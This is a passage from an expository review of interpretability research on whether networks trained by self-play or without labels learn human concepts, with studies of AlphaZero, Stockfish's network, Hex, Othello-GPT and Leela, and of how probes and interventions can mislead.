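| Queen capture | Whether the side to move can take the opponent's queen | High, after rising over the early blocks |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn | High, and rising throughout the network |
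| Threats | Stockfish 8's score for dangers such as undefended pieces | Fairly low, with a peak in the early blocks |
| Material | Stockfish 8's score for the pieces on the board | Falls in later blocks after 100,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8's bonus for combinations such as two bishops | Peaks early and is unreadable in the last block |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many of a side's pawns stand on the same colour of square as its only bishop | Low even at its best |

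McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second AlphaZero network, trained from different random weights. Which concepts became readable, and when, closely matched the first run. The exact timing doesn't generalise, because it depends on settings such as how often the updated network replaces the old one.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the human-data explanation. They also rule out two simple versions of the measurement explanation for the concepts whose probe scores started low, because the probes couldn't read those concepts from the input and a large number of random activations didn't help enough. Some probes may still have detected only something that accompanies a concept, rather than the concept itself.

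### Concepts that the probes could not read

Some concepts scored close to zero throughout, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights lowered the pawn scores. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe needs information from more squares to count them, and the penalty discourages this. If they are right, we can learn little about the network from the pawn results. But the same penalty applied to every concept, and the results don't show that a less restricted probe would have found the low-scoring ones.

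The fall in later blocks is a different problem, because the concepts were readable earlier in the same network. The network may use this information in a further calculation and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

The results for material suggest a more specific explanation. Stockfish's material score combines a count of the pieces with terms that depend on the position. The team also tested a simpler score, the difference between the two sides' totals when a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. This score became easier to read from the network with depth, while Stockfish's became harder. The later blocks therefore still contained information about who had the stronger pieces, but it no longer matched Stockfish's scoring. Earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games had also suggested that it values material differently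 from Stockfish 8.

The scores for threats similarly rose as AlphaZero became stronger, then fell as it improved further. Apparently, a self-taught network's calculations can come to resemble a human formula and later diverge from it.

AlphaZero showed these declines without training on human games, so a decline with depth isn't a sign that a network started with concepts borrowed from people. This also affects how to interpret the shift to "alien" concepts that Lomasov and colleagues inferred from a similar decline in a transformer trained on positions from human games.

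### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues also examined where the probe for Stockfish's total score went wrong. They looked at the 0.05% of test positions where the probe at block 10 of the fully trained network made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

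Suppose the players are exchanging queens. Black has just taken White's queen, and White can take Black's queen on the next move. Stockfish 8's evaluation function gives White a terrible score here, because White is a queen down. This does no harm in a real game, because Stockfish's search finishes the exchange before relying on the function. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the errors.

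The researchers had trained the probe only to reproduce Stockfish's score. If the probe had calculated that score from the positions of the pieces itself, it should also have treated White as a queen down. Its errors suggest it relied on an evaluation AlphaZero had already computed, which took the next move into account. The errors are therefore better evidence against the measurement explanation than another high probe score would be.

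Twelve positions are a small sample, but the team found them with the first combination of concept, block and training stage they tried, without adjusting the cut-off, rather than by searching for a striking example. The activations for these outliers were similar to one another. Many other groups of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers, so an extreme score alone doesn't explain what the 12 had in common.

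### How the network values the pieces

Most beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. These values aren't part of the rules, and nobody gave them to AlphaZero. To find out whether the network had arrived at them anyway, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its forecast of the game's result from the difference in the number of each kind of piece:

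v̂ = tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)

Here d_P is the number of the player's pawns minus the number of the opponent's, and the other differences are defined the same way for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The tanh function maps the sum to the range from −1 to 1, the same range as AlphaZero's forecast. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives that piece's value in pawns.

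After 128,000 training steps, the piece values, averaged across three training runs, were close to the conventional ones. This is some of the clearest evidence for the task explanation. The researchers chose which pieces to count, but the weights came from AlphaZero's forecasts, not from Stockfish's formulas. The conventional values turned out to be a good summary of what wins games, even though they appear in neither the rules nor the training data.

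The team then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material began to matter early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000, when probes also began to read them well. The timing of "space", a score for safe squares in the centre, is less certain. It emerged late according to the preprint, but in the journal version, which includes error bars from three runs, it is one of the first two scores whose weights differ from zero. The imbalance score ended up with almost no weight, which fits the finding that probes could not read it in the last block.

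These weights show which human concepts are associated with AlphaZero's forecasts, but testing whether the network calculates its forecasts from those concepts would require an intervention.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, provided a check that didn't depend on probes. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik thought had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the main improvement he noticed was in king safety. The weights also suggest that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety. But a grandmaster naturally describes games in human terms, so the agreement is better evidence about the order of learning than about whether human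 concepts are the best description.

### Openings in AlphaZero and in human history

If chess favours certain concepts, one might also expect AlphaZero to discover openings in the same order as people did. McGrath and colleagues compared its first moves with human games recorded since the fifteenth century. They measured variety by entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₀ log₂ p₂₀)

White has 20 possible first moves, and p₁ to p₂₀ are their probabilities. The entropy is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits if all 20 moves are equally likely and 0 if White always plays the same one.

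| | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end | Equally likely moves with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero over 1 million training steps | 4.32 bits | 2.86 bits | from 20 to about 7 |
| Human games from 1400–1800 to the end of the twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits | from about 1.3 to about 3.7 |

AlphaZero settled on fewer first moves as it trained, whereas human players came to use a wider range over time. Early players nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and other first moves became common much later. The contrast is partly due to the starting points, because an untrained network gives every move about the same probability, so its entropy starts at the maximum and can only fall.

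The records also differ in what they cover. The human record has only 135 games from the four centuries before 1800. McGrath and colleagues point out that human archives mostly contain games by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes games it played as a beginner. AlphaZero's training also adds noise to encourage exploration, which keeps some probability on every move.

The two histories look more alike in the moves that became popular. At first, AlphaZero gave four standard human replies to 1. e4 a combined probability of 20%, as expected for 4 of the 20 legal moves. Between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, this rose to 80%. Many human concepts became readable in the network at about the same time, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that it needed these concepts to recognise good openings. Piece values seem to have come first, followed by a rapid discovery of standard openings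 and then a long period of refinement.

The details depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. One brings out the other knight (the Berlin defence), and the other challenges the bishop with a pawn. Human experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse. Four AlphaZero networks, trained in the same way from different random weights, split evenly:

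| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These probabilities come from the network alone, without the search. Each network strongly favoured one of two moves that are about equally good, so self-play can settle on an arbitrary habit when the game doesn't force a choice. The human concepts, by contrast, became readable at similar times in both of the runs that the team probed, and the piece values were much the same in three runs. One would expect this if the structure of the game produces the concepts but leaves some choices of opening to chance.

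### The human influence that remained

The test positions still came from human games. They can't have put concepts into AlphaZero, because probing doesn't change the network's weights. They also don't explain the rise in scores during training, since the team tested the untrained network on the same positions. But human games have typical patterns, so the scores might differ on positions AlphaZero reaches in its own games.

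For one group of concepts, even the labels came from human players' moves. Each label recorded whether the next move in the game was a capture on a given square, such as d2. Two players can make different moves in the same position, so the label depends on the player as well as the position. A high score would partly show that AlphaZero's activations help to predict human moves, which is unsurprising if AlphaZero and human players both tend to take undefended pieces.

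A deeper objection is that people invented chess, and its rules give AlphaZero the pieces, check and checkmate. A network that has to choose legal moves must detect when its king is in check, so finding that concept is unsurprising. Mate threats and queen captures are more informative, but they still follow from the rules within a move. Piece values and king safety are better tests, because no rule mentions them and their importance only becomes clear over many games.

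AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, but rules aren't examples or labels, so human data still doesn't explain why it learned human chess concepts. The rules do limit how far the result generalises, because they gave AlphaZero the same game and the same goal that people had when they developed those concepts. In the natural world, nobody has specified the pieces or the goal, so the result doesn't show that a learner without human data would divide that world up as people do.

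### Test positions from self-play

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) used no human games to train or test their networks. They used small versions of chess on 4 by 5 and 6 by 6 boards, for which no archive of human games exists. One network learned the smaller game from 25,000 games against itself over 100 rounds of training, and another learned the larger game from 200,000 games over 400 rounds.

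To create test positions, the researchers had copies of the networks from different stages of training play one another, with some randomness in their moves. For each of four concepts, they collected 250,000 positions in which it was true and 250,000 in which it was false. They then trained the same kind of sparse linear probe that McGrath and colleagues used. Probes trained on random labels scored about zero.

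| Concept | 4 by 5 board | 6 by 6 board |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in material | Emerged early in training | Readable before training |
| Opponent's queen can be captured | Emerged after about 30 rounds | Emerged during training |
| Threat of checkmate | Emerged after about 50 rounds | Readable before training |
| Player is in check | Weak throughout | Emerged and kept improving |

Five of the eight results show a concept emerging through self-play, so human test positions aren't necessary for finding human concepts. In two others, probes of the larger network could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before any training, which shows why the untrained network is an important baseline. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which can carry information about the pieces through all the layers. The probe for checkmate threats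 may also have used something that often accompanies them, such as a large difference in material.

The remaining result fits poorly with the task explanation. Hammersborg and Strümke found by exhaustive search that the small game is a draw with perfect play, and their network drew almost all its games. Yet a probe could barely detect when the player was in check, although check is part of the rules. They suggest that the small board is responsible, because it changes the proportion of moves that are legal. Whatever the reason, a network can play very well without having an obvious human concept in a form that a linear probe can detect.

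The study covers only four concepts, all of which a program can calculate directly from the rules, and none is as strategic as king safety. Larger tests on full-size chess are possible with Leela Chess Zero, whose networks are public, whereas DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) applies the same probing method to Leela's networks.

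### The network inside Stockfish

Later versions of Stockfish contain both a handcrafted evaluation function and a neural network that does the same job. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two in version 14.1, using 100,000 test positions from a dataset generated by Leela rather than from human games.

It is hard to establish whether this network learned without human-designed evaluations. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, which announced the first such network in 2020, says that developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions but doesn't say which function produced them. The handcrafted function is the obvious candidate, since Stockfish had used no other until then. Ruoss and colleagues also trace the network in the later Stockfish 16 back to scores from a version that used human rules of thumb.

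By 2021, much of the training data came from self-play. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) reported that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on Leela's data. For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. In Apostol's forum thread *NNUE training set generation* (2021), Connor McMonigle wrote that Leela had labelled most of the positions. Another participant added that the developers had started training all the recent networks from earlier ones rather than from random weights.

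Human-designed evaluations therefore probably influenced the network, but mainly through its predecessors. The exact mix for the network that Pálsson and Björnsson studied is uncertain, because Stockfish 14.1 introduced a newer network design than version 14. Unlike AlphaZero, their network can't count as one trained without human influence.

If handcrafted scores had strongly shaped the network, it should agree closely with the handcrafted function. The two do agree closely on the value of the pieces, and both are close to the conventional values. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the other concepts by calculating their Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in r² from adding it to a linear model, taken over all combinations of other concepts the model might already contain.

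| Concept, as the handcrafted function defines it | Contribution to the handcrafted evaluation | Contribution to the network's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Sum over all 13 concepts | 1.000 | 0.749 |

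The handcrafted evaluation is the sum of the 13 concepts, so they explain it completely. Shapley values add up to the r² of the full model by definition, so the concepts should explain about 75% of the variation in the network's evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson instead report that a linear model of the same concepts explains less than 50%, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Either way, the network's evaluation had moved well away from the handcrafted one.

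The handcrafted score for king safety contributed little to explaining the network's evaluations, and probes found only low agreement with it. But when Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and the handcrafted function favoured opposite sides, the network was generally better at judging attacks on the king. The handcrafted function often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. The network seems to have found its own, better way to assess king safety, so the low probe score reflects the limits of the human formula more than a gap in the network.

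The study probed the network's input and its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read after that layer. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for "space", which contributed very little to the evaluation, hardly improved. The study had no untrained network as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from training. The same test would be harder to interpret on recent versions of Stockfish, because the developers added information about threatened pieces to the network's input in version 18. A probe for threats could partly read what they had put there. They removed the redundant part of this information in version 19.

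AlphaZero's r² of more than 0.75 for Stockfish's total score is weak evidence that the network represents the subtler concepts, because a probe could probably get much of that r² just from information about which side has the stronger pieces. In the Shapley analysis, material alone accounted for 57% of the variation in the handcrafted evaluation, though the figure may differ for Stockfish 8 and for positions from human games. Probes for the individual concepts are better evidence, and for king safety and mobility their scores also rose sharply around step 32,000.

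## Does the network use the concepts that a probe finds?

High probe scores for king safety and mobility don't show that AlphaZero's choice of move depends on these concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and the rest of the network scores a move as

score = 2z₁ + 0z₂

If z₂ matches king safety exactly, a probe will predict king safety perfectly, but changing z₂ cannot affect the move. Residual blocks like AlphaZero's can carry such unused information from layer to layer.

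The difference matters most for the measurement explanation, because the probe's labels can raise its score but can't affect how the network plays. If changing the activations for king safety changes the network's moves in the way a chess player would expect, the labels can't explain that change. That result would help decide between the other two explanations only if the network had learned without human games.

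Researchers have two ways to test whether a network uses a concept. A behavioural test puts the network in a situation where the right move depends on the concept. An intervention changes the network's activations but not its input.

### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and the first to join their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to play on a 9 by 9 board by AlphaZero's method, from games against itself. When it played first, it won 92% of games against MoHex, a strong conventional Hex program. Its network received the board as a flat list of cells, and nothing in the design indicated which cells were neighbours.

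The team took nine concepts from strategy guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them and either cell would connect them, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Three more concepts (crescent, trapezoid and span) are larger patterns of the same kind, and another guarantees a connection to the edge of the board. Two concern ladders, which are sequences of forced moves. The last two are about where not to play. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

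For each concept, a program generated 2,500 boards. It placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. To make boards without the concept, it scattered the pattern's pieces. The pattern was connected to the player's edges in a "short-term" version, so using it would win the game, but not in a "long-term" version.

As a control, the team rearranged the cells of every board, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns, and trained new probes on the network's activations for these boards. Selectivity was the accuracy on the real boards minus the accuracy on the rearranged ones. If every board is rearranged in the same way, a probe on the raw input should do equally well before and after, because its weights can move to the new positions. An untrained version of this network should also show no difference on average, because its random weights treat all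 cells alike. Positive selectivity is therefore a sign that training made real Hex patterns easier to read, although some of it could arise because the rearranged boards look unlike any in the agent's own games.

Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. Probes detected the short-term concepts best in the last layers and the long-term ones best in the middle layers. The two ladder concepts had low selectivity because probes could detect them easily even on rearranged boards.

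For the behavioural tests, the team built 100 boards for each concept. In the tests for the seven concepts that help a player connect, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, and only the move the concept prescribes can prevent it. In the test for the bridge, White fills one of its two cells and Black must fill the other or lose.

The tests had to be this strict because the agent's training rewarded winning, but not winning quickly. In one position that the agent was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. If the agent had not faced immediate defeat, a "wrong" move might only have been a slower way to win.

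By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts to win. Its results began to improve about halfway through training, before the probe scores did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search found the right moves first, and the network then picked up the concepts as it learned to match the search. Consistent with this, the network's own move choices started passing the tests later than the search did. The agent's early success is therefore better evidence about the search than about anything a probe could find in the network.

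In the tests for dead and captured cells, the agent instead continued each game against itself and passed if it never filled the useless cell. It failed about a quarter of these tests even at the end of training, and these two concepts were also harder to read with probes. A wasted move does not change the result when the game is already decided, and the training objective did not penalize such moves. This fits the task explanation, which predicts that a self-taught network will learn a human concept only as far as the task rewards it.

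Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal test. They didn't show that the agent goes wrong on the boards where its network fails to represent a concept, and they didn't change any activations. They also note that an agent could pass all seven winning tests by interrupting the opponent's nearly finished chain. Pass rates differed between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered, but the differences were small. The study shows that the agent's network contains these concepts and that the agent plays as if it used them, but it doesn't show that the agent's play depends on them.

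### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Interventions can show whether a network uses a concept that a probe finds. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, Othello-GPT. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

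The network was a small language model whose vocabulary consisted of 60 squares. It received a list of moves, such as "F4", and learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. A program generated its 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, so the games contained no human decisions or strategy. The predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The team also chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every training game that began with it. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the network's accuracy.

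The team trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games between people. They then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate of any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

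The board was easier to read in the network trained without human games, which shows that human games aren't necessary for learning the board. That network also had far more games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that human games are worse for learning it.

**The edit.** To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the neural probe reported a different board, with the disc on one square switched to the other colour. They did this with gradient descent, the method normally used to train weights:

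x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x)

Here x is the list of activations, and the probe's error measures how far its answer is from the edited board. Each step moves the activations slightly closer to values that the probe would read as the edited board. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer used unedited information from earlier moves and changed the disc back. The team therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

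The team then compared the network's predicted next moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If 8 moves were legal, for example, they took the network's top 8 predictions and counted the wrong and missing ones. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The measurement explanation can't easily account for this. The probe had learned only the colours of the discs, not which moves are legal, so the network itself must have computed the consequences of the edit.

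Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had done poorly because of their labels, although the results had suggested that the network represented the board in a complicated way. Those probes predicted whether a disc was black or white. When the researchers trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

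The reason is a simple piece of arithmetic. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t

A weighted sum can add m and t but can't multiply them. If the network represents m, a linear probe for colour will do badly even though the information is there. The small neural network could learn the multiplication, which explains why it succeeded.

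The new description also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to each layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. After they switched the owner of a disc this way, the predictions had 0.10 errors on average, about the same as with the earlier method. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

The Othello network organised its calculation around whose turn it was, although people usually describe the board in terms of black and white. Some parts of the network used only the current player's earlier moves, and others only the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues warn that analysts can project their preconceptions onto a network. A powerful probe may find a human concept because it is close enough to one the network uses, even if the network doesn't calculate with the human concept itself.

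The network can also find legal moves without the complete board. In the second half of the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal. Editing the board still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 at this stage, so the network seems to use both the board and some other method.

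In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar board features. Othello-GPT is strong evidence that networks can use what probes find. But the contents of the board, like check in chess, follow directly from the rules, so Othello-GPT is weaker evidence about strategic concepts such as king safety.

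### Looking ahead in chess

Chess players plan by imagining a move, the opponent's reply and their own next move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Leela Chess Zero network does something similar without a search program. The network trained on no human games. It learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, though its targets came from look-ahead searches run during those games. It is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time.

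The team began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker Leela network didn't, because such puzzles probably can't be solved by simple rules of thumb. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

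To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the solution. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations of a single square from the changed position into the calculation for the original one. This is called activation patching. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability

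Patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential of the other squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 when patched.

They also found a part of the network that often carried information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. This part has one attention weight for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. It was one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and removing the other 4,095 in the same part had a much smaller effect.

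Finally, a probe predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% for an untrained network. The interventions show that the network used this information. However, the team chose difficult puzzles with one clear solution, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. The study therefore shows only that the network looks ahead in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found that look-ahead in Leela depends heavily on the position. It sometimes extended to positions seven moves ahead (counting both players' moves) and covered several lines of play.

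### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A concept can influence a network's calculation without deciding the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same Leela network by converting each layer's activations directly into move probabilities. In many puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability at a middle layer but not at the end. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

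Look-ahead still worked in the puzzles whose solutions were forgotten. The square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

To find out why, the team measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that increased one of Stockfish 8's scores, such as the safety of the player's own king:

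preference = Σ (probability of move m) × (score after m − score before m)

If the network gives 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points. The early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the later layers increasingly favoured safety.

The team then shifted the activations in the direction that most reduced this preference for safety. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Reducing the weight on the player's own king safety also helped, while shifts in random directions had much less effect.

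This result comes closer than the AlphaZero probes to showing that a self-taught network uses king safety and threats, because the human formulas predicted which changes to the activations would make the network play more aggressively. But Sandmann and colleagues derived the directions from the network's move preferences, not from activations that a probe had linked to king safety. The network may have a general tendency towards cautious moves that Stockfish's formulas partly capture, without calculating king safety as a separate quantity.

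Two further results support this more modest interpretation. The network also solved more puzzles with shifts based on other chess concepts than with random shifts, although the safety concepts had the largest and most consistent effects. With the best shift, it solved about a third of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the shift did more than recover solutions that a preference for safe play had suppressed. Puzzles tend to reward bold play, so almost any shift towards bolder play may help.

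### Tracing single features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined smaller steps in the calculation of Leela's BT4, a newer network from the same programme of self-play and search. They replaced its layers with sparse models that imitate each layer's calculation using a few active features at a time. They trained these models on positions from human Lichess games, so human data could influence which features the models found, but not what the network had learned.

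In the main example, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature was active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7, where a black knight stood next to a rook on f7, but not on h7, because the knight blocked the rook.

When the team copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This makes sense, because taking a defended pawn would lose the queen instead of giving mate. Features for queen attacks on h7 also switched off. An independent check supported the description of the rook feature, which fitted 99.3% of the squares where the feature was active. However, the feature was active on only 23.8% of the squares that fitted the description.

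A concept may still be important even if blocking it has a small effect. The mate also depends on a white bishop on d3 that protects the queen on h7. Three features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that path for all three reduced the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger intervention, which pushed the activations in the opposite direction, reduced it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues suggest that several layers contain features with similar functions, so others can compensate when some are blocked. But the stronger intervention may have done more than remove the information about the bishop.

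### How interventions mislead

An intervention shows how a network normally works only if the changed activations resemble those the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this condition fails. Suppose a layer has two activations, and their natural values fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the disc, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 ≈ 1.41 from its centre. The team found that three common kinds of intervention produced unnatural activations in real networks.

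An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. But an unnatural activation can also switch on part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a unit computes max(0, z − 10) and z never rises above 8 on real inputs. The unit outputs 0 on all of them, so the network never uses it. An intervention that raises z to 15 makes the unit output 5. If this happens to favour the expected answer, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network uses the concept.

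In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted units like this in four language models. The units were inactive on every test sentence, but interventions could activate them. One popular method searches for the direction in a layer that best produces the expected answer. They used it to change the gender of a pronoun. When the planted units were of a kind that became visibly abnormal when active, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on them. Measuring how far the changed activations lay from natural ones didn't reliably reveal this dependence.

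Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary networks. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, a restricted version of the search method showed such signs in about 30% of its successes on one grammar task. The test can miss cases where each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal.

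The game studies differ in how exposed they are to this problem. In Othello-GPT, the researchers fitted their edits to the contents of the board, not to the legal moves, so the fitting couldn't select for a hidden route to the right moves. Sandmann and colleagues derived their directions from the network's moves, which makes their result more vulnerable. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from real positions, but combining one square's activations from one position with the other 63 squares' activations from another may create a pattern that the network never produces on its own. Their comparisons with other squares and other attention weights rule out general damage as the explanation, but they don't rule out every hidden route.

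**Entangled concepts.** An intervention can also change more than the concept it targets. Let u and v be directions of length 1 that represent king safety and threats. Moving the activations a distance α along u changes the reading for threats by

change = α (u · v)

If the directions for king safety and threats have a cosine similarity of 0.6, shifting the activations 5 units along the king safety direction also shifts them 3 units along the threats direction. The network's moves may then change because of the shift in threats, but the researcher will attribute the change to king safety.

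Some of these side effects are legitimate, because removing a pawn in a real game can expose the king, open a path for a rook and leave another piece undefended. When Lin and colleagues switched off the feature for White's pawn on g2, a feature for queen exchanges weakened by 37%, and the square marked by a feature for rook or queen threats changed from g2 to g7. A network that accounted for these consequences would have to change several features at once.

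In this case the researchers could check the edit against reality, by taking the pawn off the board and running the network normally:

| White's move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The two changes had almost the same effect, which makes a hidden route or an accidental side effect unlikely. The same check is harder for king safety, because no single change to the board alters only a king's safety.

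## Do vision networks trained without labels form groups that people recognise?

Nothing in a photograph defines a dog the way the rules of chess define a rook. If a vision network trained without labels groups dogs together, either dogs look alike enough to make the group useful, or people influenced the result through the photographs, the training method or the test. The 2017 comparison, which used a fixed list of concepts, found few object detectors among the single units of early self-supervised networks. Later researchers studied stronger networks and looked for concepts in whole representations.

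### Ten examples and two new pictures

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested whether people could learn a network's own groups from examples. They did not use a list of concepts. They studied two networks, SeLa and MoCo, trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. SeLa sorts the photographs into 3,000 groups while it learns. MoCo learns to match different crops of the same photograph and forms no groups, so the team divided its representations into 3,000 groups with k-means, which puts pictures with similar activations together.

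In each test, an online worker saw ten random pictures from one group and two new pictures, only one of which came from that group. The worker chose which new picture fitted better with the ten, without having to name what they had in common. A group's coherence is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%.

The team also measured how well each group agreed with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which they called purity:

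purity = 1 − H / log 1000, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀₀₀ log p₁₀₀₀)

Here p₁ to p₁₀₀₀ are the shares of the group's pictures that carry each label. A group with a single label has a purity of 1. An even mix of 10 labels gives 0.67, an even mix of 32 gives about 0.5, and an even mix of 63 gives about 0.4. A group with a purity of 0.5 can therefore look very jumbled to anyone who has only the labels.

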